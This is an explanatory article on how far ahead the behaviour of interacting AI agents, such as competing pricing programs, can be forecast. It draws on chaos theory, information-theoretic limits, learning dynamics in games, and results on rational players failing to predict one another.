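# Forecast horizons for AI agents acting in interactive multi-agent environments

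## What a forecast horizon is and how it is measured

A forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no longer good enough to use. Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about. Meteorologists developed the idea of a forecast horizon for weather in the 1960s, and ecologists and physicists have since adapted it. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal with little supervision. Many of these agents act among people and other programs that watch them and change their behaviour in response, which makes the consequences of an action harder to foresee the further ahead one looks.

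Suppose an agent sets prices for a small online shop that sells bicycle lights. A dozen rivals sell the same lights, most of them using their own pricing programs, and each program adjusts to the others several times a day. After cutting its price by a dollar, the agent might forecast what the cheapest rival will charge an hour later, the next day, or a month later.

The forecast horizon depends partly on who is forecasting, so the same market can have two quite different horizons. The agent sees the posted prices and its own sales but knows nothing of its rivals' stock or rules, and it must post a price within the hour whether or not it can predict how they will respond. The company that runs the marketplace is an overseer, meaning a developer, operator or regulator who watches an agent from outside and can intervene. It may hold logs of every price change and may be able to rerun the morning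 in simulation without the one-dollar cut, and it can freeze prices if things go badly.

There is also a logical difference. *Predictability*, a long review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, assumes an external observer throughout, expressly to avoid the problem of self-prediction. The pricing agent cannot avoid this problem, because its rivals will react partly to its own next moves. An overseer who intervenes is no longer an external observer either.

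### What has to be settled first

An agent's forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which its forecast error exceeds a set tolerance or its forecast no longer beats a baseline. Lead time is how far ahead the forecast is made. The tolerance is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and the baseline is a crude forecast that any serious one should beat. The horizon also depends on the quantity being forecast, such as the lowest price among rivals at a given minute or the average price over a week, so the forecaster must choose that quantity before measuring the horizon. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) brought the term into ecology in much this form.

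How much forecast error is acceptable depends on the user. A temperature forecast that is off by 2°C is good enough for most purposes, but *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht et al., 2024) points out that it may be inadequate for a farmer whose crop depends on a narrower margin.

A measured horizon depends on the baseline the forecast is compared with. Persistence predicts that things will stay as they are, for example that the cheapest rival will charge the same price tomorrow as today. The long-run average, which meteorologists call climatology, ignores today's price and predicts the usual one for the season. Persistence tends to be hard to beat at short lead times and the average at long ones, so a forecaster can lengthen a reported horizon by choosing the weaker baseline. The usual measure is a skill score, 1 − E/E_b, where E is the forecast's error and E_b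 the baseline's. The score is positive when the forecast has the smaller error. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), on airborne particles, defines the horizon as the longest of seven lead times with a positive score against persistence, or zero if there is none. This is a practical criterion and doesn't show what a better model could do. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) treats its own horizons as indicative because they change with how one defines and calibrates the climatology.

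The measured horizon also depends on how forecasts are averaged. *Forecast error growth* (Chu et al., 2024) distinguishes the horizon of the average forecast from the average horizon of forecasts. Suppose nine out of ten forecasts stay within tolerance for 20 steps, while the tenth is so wrong at step 3 that it pushes the mean error past the tolerance. The first measure gives 3 steps and the second gives 18.3. An overseer worried about rare failures would want the first measure, while one worried about typical performance would want the second.

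Terms also differ between fields. Petchey and colleagues use "forecast horizon" for what Wesselkamp and colleagues call the "forecast limit", and Wesselkamp and colleagues use "horizon" for the period a forecast covers. The "time horizon" in AI capability tests is a different quantity. It is the length of task a model can finish, usually measured by how long a person would need. A model could complete a programming task that would take a person a day and still be unable to predict its rivals' prices an hour ahead.

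### One course of events, or the range of outcomes

A trajectory forecast predicts the course of one run of events, while a distributional forecast predicts how often each outcome would occur over many runs, or averages over time. For example, no one can say in January whether it will rain in Geneva on 14 July (weather), but the average July rainfall is easy to state in advance (climate).

*Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) recounts that the meteorologist Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability in 1975. The first kind comes from knowing the system's starting state, and chaos reduces it over time. The second kind comes from knowing the outside influences on the system, and it can last far longer. A distributional forecast can draw on both. For example, the starting state still narrows the range of likely weather ten days ahead, but only the outside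 influences do so ten years ahead.

Simple algebra shows why the trajectory forecast fails first. Suppose the true value and a simulated trajectory both vary around the same long-run average with variance σ². If the correlation between them is ρ, the trajectory's mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Always forecasting the average gives an error of σ², so the trajectory is less accurate than the average once ρ drops below one half. At ρ = 0 its mean squared error is twice as large, however realistic it looks. Two machine-learning weather models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, follow this pattern. In the comparison in *VistaCast* (2026), their single trajectories are accurate in the first week, but their errors exceed those of climatology soon after two weeks.

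A forecast of the whole distribution can do better, because it can widen as uncertainty grows. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, tested this on a year of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each forecast was an ensemble of many runs of one model from slightly different starts. They scored each ensemble by the squared gap between its cumulative distribution and what then happened, and set the horizon at the point where the ensembles stopped being significantly better than climatology. The horizon was 16 to 23 days for the weather at one place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over larger areas and longer periods.

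Distributional forecasts can do worse than climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes, even though in principle they can always fall back on it. *Probabilistic Transformers* reports that existing physics-based ensembles perform substantially worse than climatology at long lead times because their distributions do not converge to it.

For the marketplace, this suggests that an overseer who cannot forecast the price on a given day next spring may still be able to forecast how many days the price will be below cost. That forecast depends on the long-run distribution of prices staying fairly stable, as it does for weather. But pricing programs are adaptive agents, which change their behaviour in response to what others do, so last year's distribution may reflect rules that sellers no longer use.

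### How fast an error grows

The best-known formula for a horizon concerns systems that amplify small differences. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. If the forecaster's estimate of the starting state is off by δ0, the error after t steps is about δ0·e^(λt). Setting this equal to the tolerance Δ and solving for the time gives

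T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ0).

With λ = 0.5 per step, a starting error δ0 of 0.01 and a tolerance Δ of 1, the horizon is ln(100)/0.5, or 9.2 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 4.6 steps, and doubling the horizon to 18.4 steps takes a hundredfold improvement. A system with half the λ would also have an 18.4-step horizon, without any better measurement. This is why Boffetta and colleagues describe the horizon as basically determined by λ and only weakly dependent on δ0 and Δ.

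Weather forecasting shows that a weak dependence can still matter. According to Buizza and Leutbecher, a 1966 study put the doubling time of errors at five days, which implied a limit of about two weeks given the measurements of the period. Later estimates of the doubling time fell to three days, then two, then 1.5. The study that found 1.5 days also found skill out to about three weeks after correcting for the model's bias, although the formula alone would predict a shorter horizon than before. The earlier doubling times were longer because older models left out the smaller, faster motions, and the horizon grew because starting states and models had both improved.

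The formula also assumes that the error stays very small, and the errors people care about often aren't. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate λ(δ) that depends on the current size of the error, and adds up the time the error spends at each size:

T = ∫ d ln δ / λ(δ), from the starting error to the tolerance.

When large errors grow more slowly than small ones, the horizon is longer than the simple formula gives. In the example, if λ is 0.5 until the error reaches 0.1 and 0.25 after that, the horizon is 13.8 steps instead of 9.2.

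If errors grow faster the smaller they are, each improvement in measuring the initial state extends the forecast horizon by less than the one before, and the horizon can have a finite limit. Lorenz found such a limit in 1969 in a simplified model of the atmosphere. In one configuration, it was 16.8 days, however small the initial error. Researchers dispute whether the real atmosphere has such a limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites recent work arguing that the 1969 model lacks processes needed to settle the question.

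Many systems don't amplify errors exponentially. If the rival's price moves up or down at random every hour by a typical amount s, and nothing magnifies these steps, the typical error after t steps is s√t. It reaches the tolerance Δ after (Δ/s)² steps, which is the horizon. With s = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the horizon is 100 steps. A starting error of 0.01 shortens it by only about a hundredth of a step, so measuring the starting price more precisely barely helps, whereas halving s quadruples the horizon.

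In other systems, starting errors shrink over time. With λ = −0.5, an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0001 in 9.2 steps, so the starting error doesn't limit the forecast horizon. Two pricing programs that reach the same price from any starting point would behave this way. Learning agents sometimes converge like this, and sometimes cycle or move chaotically forever.

### Comparing parallel runs

Researchers rarely know λ in advance for a group of interacting agents. If they have a simulation, they can start many runs from nearly the same state and measure how the spread among them grows with lead time. When that spread equals the spread among runs started from arbitrary states, knowing the starting state no longer helps predict later states, and that lead time is a horizon.

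The method needs no observations of the real system, but it assumes the model is correct. Wesselkamp and colleagues therefore treat its result, which they call the potential forecast limit, as an upper bound. Comparing forecasts with real outcomes gives the lower bound. A marketplace operator who only reruns simulated sellers gets an optimistic estimate of the horizon. The runs may agree closely and all be wrong, so forecasters also compare the spread of the runs with the actual error. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the ratio of the two is near 1.

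Boffetta and colleagues distinguish two ways to compare runs of a system that involves randomness, such as a program that draws random numbers. One compares runs with the same random draws and slightly different starts, which measures only how small differences grow. The other compares runs with different draws, so it also includes the effect of chance. The two can give very different horizons in systems that alternate between calm stretches and sudden bursts. An overseer who has logged the random seeds can make both comparisons. Only the second applies to the pricing agent's own forecasts, because the agent cannot know its rivals' draws.

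### Limits from entropy

When there is no simulation, only a long record of behaviour, information theory can still give an upper limit on prediction accuracy. The entropy of a sequence, S, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next entry given all the earlier ones. Fano's inequality converts this entropy into the maximum accuracy any predictor could achieve.

The argument, as Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, lay it out, runs as follows. The best possible forecaster always names the most probable next entry and is right with some probability Π. Keep that probability and spread the remaining 1 − Π evenly over the other N − 1 possibilities. Flattening a distribution in this way can only raise its entropy, so the true entropy is at most that of the flattened version. The largest Π compatible with the data therefore solves

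S = −Π log2 Π − (1 − Π) log2(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log2(N − 1).

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) applied this to 45,000 mobile phone users, using hourly records over three months of which phone tower each user was near. It estimated the entropy with a method from data compression, which works because repetitive sequences compress well. For a typical user the entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.8 = 1.74 equally likely places, compared with about 64 if they moved at random. Putting S = 0.8 and N = 64 into the equation gives Π of about 0.93. The ceiling clustered near 93% across the population, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

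The number became a standard benchmark, though most later work has qualified it. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used satellite positioning data from 604 people. At similar scales of space and time, they found that the forecast "same place as now" was right 88% of the time, against a ceiling of 95.5%, so persistence accounted for nearly all of the predictability. When they predicted only where people would go next, ignoring how long they stayed put, the ceiling fell to 71%, and a simple forecast based on the current place was right 40% of the time.

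Other critics doubt that the calculated ceiling is a true upper limit. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, trained neural networks that exceeded it on real data. They attribute this to long-range dependencies in people's movements, which the compression method misses, so it overstates the entropy and sets the limit too low. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* points out that the method also uses only the order of places and leaves out the time of day, which would make a postal worker's regular return to the depot easy to predict. N can cause the opposite error, setting the ceiling too high, because it counts every familiar place even though a person can't reach all of them in one step. Xu and colleagues describe a correction for this that lowers the ceiling by more than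 30% in some settings.

Fano's inequality still holds, but the estimates that go into it and the choice of question are weak points. The ceiling also has two limits that matter for interacting agents. It applies to accuracy at one fixed lead time, the next hour in Song's case, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn against confusing it with a horizon. It also relies on regularities in a long past record, which is poor evidence about a rival that recently changed its pricing rule.

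### Where predictability is lost

Small errors in the starting state grow over time, at a rate measured by λ. Measuring that state more accurately extends the forecast horizon, but as shown above, even a large improvement in accuracy extends it only a little. Chance also limits the horizon, separately from these errors. Petchey and colleagues simulated an animal population in a chaotic regime and tried to forecast it with slightly wrong inputs. The forecasts became worthless within 30 generations. When they added chance in individual births and deaths, the horizon became very short however accurate the inputs were.

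A wrong model is the third source. In the same simulation, when the forecaster's estimate of the population's growth rate was poor, a more accurate count of the starting population did not improve the forecast. Errors in the model and in the starting state can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to adjust GraphCast's starting states until the model reproduced that weather as closely as possible. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and a smaller set of forecasts with a longer adjustment period kept some skill to 33 days. Because the adjustments were made in hindsight, the result shows that such starting states exist, but not whether anyone could find them in time. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, so part of the adjustment had evidently been compensating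 for GraphCast's own flaws.

In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state and got a similar improvement. They got the two models to nearly agree only by requiring that any change to the starting state also help Pangu-Weather, which narrowed the gap between the models' error reductions from 64% to 10%. When an overseer's forecast of a group of agents fails, the failure alone likewise doesn't show whether to collect better data or repair the model. A second, independently built model is one of the few ways to find out. The problem is worse for models that take their own predictions as input, since their errors compound at each step.

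The fourth source is adaptation by other agents, which weather forecasters do not face. Rival sellers learn from the agent's prices and may respond to what they expect it to do, so the rules of the system change while the forecast is running. The closest parallel in the older literature is evolution. Petchey and colleagues simulated competing species and forecast them with a model that left evolution out. The horizons for one species' abundance and for the total mass of all species were about the same when the simulated species did not evolve, but the total had consistently the longer horizon when they did, perhaps because other species made up for the decline of any one. In the bicycle-light market, total sales might likewise stay forecastable for longer than individual prices. But sellers can also copy one another and all move together, which the simulated species could not do.

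## Learning agents that never settle down

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can do better by changing alone. In many games, learning agents never reach one, even when the payoffs and learning rules stay fixed and nothing happens by chance. Rival sellers, for example, may keep the prices that work and drop the ones that don't without ever settling, so they may not become easier to forecast as they learn about one another.

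In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the matcher shows heads, the other player does best with tails, so the matcher switches to tails, the other switches to heads, and so on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why this cycle need not end. A program that learns alone eventually runs out of ways to improve its objective, but players who learn together generally have no single quantity that all of them are improving, and one player's gain can undo another's.

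### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed how irregular such learning can become. Two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each has a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for the three moves, and gradually shifts it towards the moves that do better than average. For the first player the rule is

dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay],

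where x_i is the probability of move i, y is the opponent's mixed strategy and A is the table of payoffs. The first term in the brackets is what move i earns against the opponent's current mix, and the second is what the player earns on average. This is the replicator equation, which biologists also use to model evolution. The Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, while a tie scores ε for one player and −ε for the other. When ε is 0, the strategies circle in a regular pattern and never approach the equilibrium. When ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some starting strategies lead to chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent that Sato and colleagues list is about 0.06 per unit of time. At that rate, a small error grows a hundredfold in about 75 units.

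Other starting strategies in the same game lead to regular play, and some are very close to strategies that lead to chaos. With ε at 0.5, play was chaotic when the first player began by choosing paper 4% of the time, but regular at 5%. A forecaster who knows the starting strategies only approximately may therefore be unable to tell whether play will be chaotic or regular.

The long-run average payoff is much easier to forecast. On all of these trajectories, chaotic or regular, each player receives the equilibrium payoff on average, although the payoff at any one step can be well above or below it. Other games lack this guarantee. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model of many agents with closely aligned interests, where chaotic learning leaves them worse off on average than at equilibrium.

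Sato and colleagues also tested games in which the two players' payoffs for a tie don't sum to zero. When the sum is negative, the players cycle from rock to paper to scissors and stay near each move longer on every cycle, so a forecast that the current move will continue is right for longer each time. When the sum is positive, the time spent near each move still increases on average, but irregularly.

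A player who spots a regular pattern in an opponent's learning can exploit it. Sato and colleagues therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos, since neither leaves a pattern to exploit. People don't seem to reach either state. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), volunteers played repeatedly against randomly assigned opponents, and the group's overall choices showed persistent cycles.

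### Experience-weighted attraction learning

Experience-weighted attraction learning (EWA) lets players gradually forget old experience, unlike the replicator equation, in which they never forget. The economists Camerer and Ho introduced EWA to describe how people learn in experiments. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* treats several other common rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, as special cases of EWA.

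Suppose the agent that sells bicycle lights chooses among several prices. It keeps a score for each price, called an attraction, and after each round it updates the attraction Q_i of price i:

Q_i(t+1) = (1 − α) Q_i(t) + π_i(t).

Here π_i(t) is what price i would have earned on average against the rivals' current strategies. The agent updates every price this way, including those it didn't charge. It then turns the attractions into probabilities:

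x_i = e^(βQ_i) / Σ_k e^(βQ_k).

The memory-loss rate α ranges from 0, where the agent weights all past rounds equally, to 1, where it counts only the latest. The intensity of choice, β, determines how strongly the agent favours prices with higher attractions. When β is 0, the agent ignores attractions and chooses at random, and when β is very high, it nearly always picks the price with the highest attraction. The update uses average payoffs, so the model is deterministic. It approximates players who play many rounds between small adjustments.

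The ratio α/β matters for stability because it determines how strongly an agent favours the better price. If one price keeps earning 1 more per round than another, the gap between their attractions settles at 1/α, and the odds of choosing the better price settle at e^(β/α) to 1. With α and β both at 0.1, the odds are 2.7 to 1. If α falls to 0.02, they rise to 148 to 1. The agent with the longer memory therefore commits almost completely to the better price. This gives its rivals a strong reason to change their own prices, which may then remove the advantage. Forgetting damps this process by pulling every player back towards an even mix.

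The payoff correlation Γ is a property of the game itself. It is −1 when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, 0 when their payoffs are unrelated, and positive when players tend to do well together. Opposed interests give each player a reason to keep moving away from whatever suits the other, while shared interests help them settle.

### Games with random payoffs

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked how often EWA learners settle in games with many possible moves. They gave each of two players 50 moves, with fixed payoffs drawn at random. Each player's 50 move probabilities must add up to 1, so 98 numbers describe the state of play.

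Play converged to a fixed point mainly when the players' interests were strongly opposed and their memories short. It tended to cycle or become chaotic when memories were long and payoffs nearly unrelated. The most complicated chaos appeared at a Γ of about −0.6 with long memories, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. In one such case, the probability of a move sometimes fell as low as 10^−72 before the move came back into frequent use. An overseer who estimated probabilities from recent play would have concluded that the players never used that move.

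Cycles and simple chaos still allow some forecasting. An observer can search the record for a moment that resembles the present and predict that events will unfold as they did then. This method fails when the chaos has many dimensions, or independent directions of movement, because the record almost never contains a close match. Sato and colleagues estimate that the amount of data needed becomes enormous at about five dimensions.

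The players' payoffs also went through calm stretches and sudden bursts of change, so a forecast horizon measured during a calm stretch could be far too long.

Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values of α and β that other researchers had fitted to people's behaviour, and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic region. But the fitted values varied widely between games, and most of the experiments used games with only a few moves.

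### What happens as players are added

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the model to more players. One set of examples had three players with 20 actions each, Γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05. Play quickly reached a fixed point at α = 0.1, cycled at α = 0.038 and was chaotic at α = 0.037. At α = 0.01 the chaos was high-dimensional, and the probability of a single action varied over time by a factor of up to 10^20.

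More generally, when players forgot quickly relative to β, play converged to the same fixed point from any starting strategies. When they forgot slowly, the outcome depended on Γ. Play between players with opposed interests usually became chaotic, with cycles common near the boundary of the stable region. Players with shared interests usually settled at one of several fixed points. A forecaster needs to know the starting strategies well enough to predict which fixed point they will reach, but once play has settled, the forecast horizon has no obvious limit.

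A fixed point isn't always a Nash equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) note that the two coincide only as α approaches 0. Players who forget quickly are easy to forecast partly because they respond weakly to what they learn.

The simulations had to stay small, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated two to five players, reducing the number of actions from 50 to 4 as they added players. They ran each setting from 500 random starts for up to 500,000 steps and classed a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat. This test can mistake slow convergence for chaos, and some runs did look chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling. They report that Lyapunov exponents confirm that most of the unsettled runs were chaotic, but they don't publish the calculations.

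For larger numbers of players they used methods from the physics of disordered materials, which apply when each player has very many actions. When payoffs are unrelated, p players converge to a single fixed point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled to allow for the number of actions. With one rival the threshold is 1.65. With the dozen rivals in the bicycle-light market it is 5.7, so the sellers would have to forget about three and a half times as fast relative to β. The same threshold holds approximately for all negative values of Γ when there are many players. Any fixed α/β therefore ends up in the unstable region once enough players join. The small simulations were more stable than this theory predicts, and the match was worst for five players with four actions each.

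Chaotic play in these models can still have a long forecast horizon, measured in rounds. If every player halves both α and β, play follows nearly the same course but takes about twice as many rounds, so the horizon roughly doubles. A marketplace operator could lengthen the horizon by limiting how quickly pricing programs adjust, even if prices never settled.

### Learning that can imitate a computer

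Chaos limits forecasters who know the starting strategies imperfectly. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved that players following the replicator equation can simulate any computer program. This also limits forecasters who know the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting strategies exactly.

Their proof starts from other mathematicians' equations for a point moving on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. The point's motion simulates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program and its input determine where the point starts, and the point enters a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. Andrade and colleagues translated this motion exactly into a game between two players with the same payoffs and the same starting strategy. When the point enters the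 region, the players' strategies reach a corresponding set of values.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A procedure that could determine, for every game, whether play ever reaches a given state would also solve Turing's problem, so it can't exist. Whether play ever reaches an equilibrium is the same kind of question. An overseer therefore cannot have a tool that correctly determines, for every market, whether prices will ever fall below cost.

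The theorem has little bearing on forecasts with a deadline. An overseer who knew the rules and starting strategies exactly could find out whether prices will fall below cost within a week by simulating the week. Andrade and colleagues also stress that, even without a deadline, the question may be decidable for particular games. Their construction may need a very large game. The only upper limit they give on the number of actions it needs is about 10^17, though they expect the true minimum to be lower.

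The result also assumes that strategies change continuously, while real learning programs update in steps. For the step-by-step version of the rule, simulation has been shown only for programs with a known limit on running time, because the error from taking steps may grow exponentially. Whether the full result holds for learners that update in steps is an open question.

### Games in which learning converges

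Random payoffs may exaggerate the problem, because real games have structure. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, applied EWA to all types of game with two players and two actions each. Play converged when repeatedly ruling out inferior actions left only one outcome, and when both players gained from coordinating. Cycles and chaos appeared in games like matching pennies, where the players' best responses form a loop, but only when the players adjusted quickly enough.

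Researchers have also proved convergence for larger games, including potential games. These have a single function, absent in matching pennies, that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. Even in potential games, learners can overshoot if they adjust in large steps, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) reports chaos in congestion games, such as those where drivers choose between routes.

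The bicycle-light market may be closer to a supermodular game, in which players gain more from raising their actions when others raise theirs. Price competition between similar products often works this way, since a seller can usually charge more when its rivals do. Pangallo and colleagues cite a 1991 proof by Milgrom and Roberts that adaptive learners in such games end up using only strategies that survive the repeated elimination of inferior ones. If few strategies survive, the sellers' prices will stay within a narrow range, regardless of the results for random games.

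Whether agents settle down also depends on their learning rule. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that several standard rules fail to converge in two-player zero-sum games, while modified versions of gradient descent succeed. But a rule that works in one kind of game can fail in another. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) compares a standard rule called multiplicative weights with an "optimistic" version that anticipates the next payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, the optimistic version converges while the standard one is chaotic, meaning that small differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially. In games where both players always receive the same payoff, the optimistic version is the chaotic one. Cheung and Tao also proved that a two-player game with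 randomly chosen payoffs has a real chance of being chaotic under the standard rule.

Nobody has found a practical learning rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that converging rules exist, at least for games without exact numerical coincidences in their payoffs. The simplest rule is to pick an equilibrium and move directly towards it, but computing a single step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has steps that are too hard to compute efficiently, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Foster and Young proved a separate impossibility result about players who try to predict one another.

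Forecasts of averages often remain accurate when forecasts of particular strategies fail. In two-player zero-sum games, many learning rules that never settle still have long-run average strategies that converge to a Nash equilibrium. With more players or less opposed interests, the standard result guarantees only that the averages approach a broader set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) notes that these can be far from any Nash equilibrium.

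Random disturbances make convergence harder still. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) proves that strategies themselves converge in a restricted class of games if players adjust by smaller and smaller amounts over time. But a pricing program in a changing market has to keep adjusting. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that learners who keep adjusting under persistent noise don't converge in general. In strongly monotone games, where the players' incentives together pull them back towards equilibrium, they may wander away infinitely often, but they always return and spend most of their time nearby. An overseer of such a market could forecast how often prices would be near equilibrium without knowing when they would next leave it, but in other games even that forecast can fail.

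### Do AI agents learn this way?

The closest match among AI systems is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes chaos as one of the main obstacles to proving that such programs converge. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) lists auctions with automated bidders among the practical settings where simple learning rules can switch from converging to cycling or behaving chaotically.

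Agents built on language models usually adapt by reading the record of past play and reasoning about it rather than keeping a numerical score for each action. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which such agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. They must update their beliefs about opponents by Bayes' rule and learn to respond nearly optimally to those beliefs. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and repeated games often have many equilibria, so much of the forecasting problem remains unsolved. The experiments cover five repeated games in which each model plays against a copy of itself, which may be easier than playing against a different model.

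Different models can also learn in different ways. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested several models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Over repeated rounds, the choices of GPT-4o and Mistral Large drifted in opposite directions. A forecaster studying a market with both would probably need to account for how each one learns separately.

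## Predicting agents who respond to the prediction

When learning is chaotic, forecasts fail because small errors grow over many rounds. A forecast can also fail because someone uses it. When an agent acts on its forecast, or an overseer announces one, other agents may notice and change their plans. This can make even a one-step forecast wrong, and measuring the starting state more precisely doesn't help.

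### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Suppose two sellers decide each morning whether to discount front lights or rear lights. The larger seller can undercut the smaller one, so it does best when both discount the same product, while the smaller seller does best when they discount different products. This is a version of matching pennies. Each seller knows its own profits but not exactly what its rival earns.

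In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that perfectly rational players in some repeated games may never learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every move some probability, as in matching pennies, and add a small, bounded random amount to each payoff before play begins. Each player sees only its own payoffs, but both know the distribution of the random amounts. The players then repeat the game forever and see every past move.

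A player "learns to predict" if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities for the rival's next move and the probabilities the rival actually uses shrinks to zero. This standard is lenient, because a forecast of 50% for each side is perfect against a rival who tosses a fair coin, and rare bad forecasts don't count.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the next round. Suppose both sellers forecast well. If the larger one were certain to discount front lights, the smaller one would foresee this and discount rear lights. The larger one would foresee that too and switch to rear lights, which contradicts the assumption that it was certain to discount front lights. So if both sellers forecast well, at least one of them must choose at random.

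A rational seller does this only when both options have exactly the same expected profit. If the smaller seller thinks its rival has a 12.7% chance of discounting front lights, it needs

0.127a + 0.873b = 0.127c + 0.873d,

where a and b are its profits from discounting front lights when the rival chooses front or rear, and c and d are its profits from discounting rear lights. The forecast of 12.7% depends on the seller's initial beliefs and the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves can occur by any given day. Only finitely many such equations could matter that day, and randomly drawn payoffs satisfy any one of them with probability zero. So the sellers almost never have a reason to randomise, and they can't both forecast well.

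The proof is longer for players who plan ahead, because they could reward and punish each other in predictable ways without randomising. Either player can guarantee an average payoff near zero by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs always add up to nearly zero. Foster and Young show that if the players forecast each other accurately, neither can expect to do much better than zero. If one player strongly favoured a move, the other could exploit this to earn more, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. To do so, each would have to be exactly indifferent between repeating one move throughout those rounds and repeating the other, which again has probability zero.

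The theorem shows that, if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, forecast probabilities differ substantially from the true ones "a positive fraction of the time", which need not be most of the time. A weaker form of the theorem covers any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts, but it shows only that the failure has some positive probability, which could be tiny.

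An overseer may still be able to forecast averages, as with the learners in the previous section. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes the rival will choose each move as often as it has in the past and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the moves approach the equilibrium even though the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

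The proof also requires perfect rationality. A seller that ignores a difference of a hundredth of a cent can keep randomising. So can the learners in the previous section, whose probabilities shift gradually as one option becomes more profitable. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies almost-rational players who keep a hypothesis about each opponent's strategy, test it frequently against recent moves and replace it when it fails.

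### Beliefs that allow for the truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their players start with beliefs about the strategies their opponents will follow throughout a repeated game, and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the initial beliefs give the opponents' actual strategies any positive probability, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

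Even a tiny initial probability on the rival's true rule is enough to limit the seller's forecasting mistakes. Suppose the rule is deterministic and the seller initially gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Each time the seller gives the rival's next move only a 50% chance, seeing that move doubles the probability it gives to the true rule. This probability can't exceed 1, so the seller can make that mistake at most 19 times. But the mistakes could come at any time, so the seller can't say in advance when its forecasts will become reliable.

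Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about the players' initial beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer assume that these beliefs include what the other players are actually doing. Foster and Young allow any initial beliefs, and their result implies that, for almost all payoffs in their games, at least one player's beliefs must leave out what the other is actually doing.

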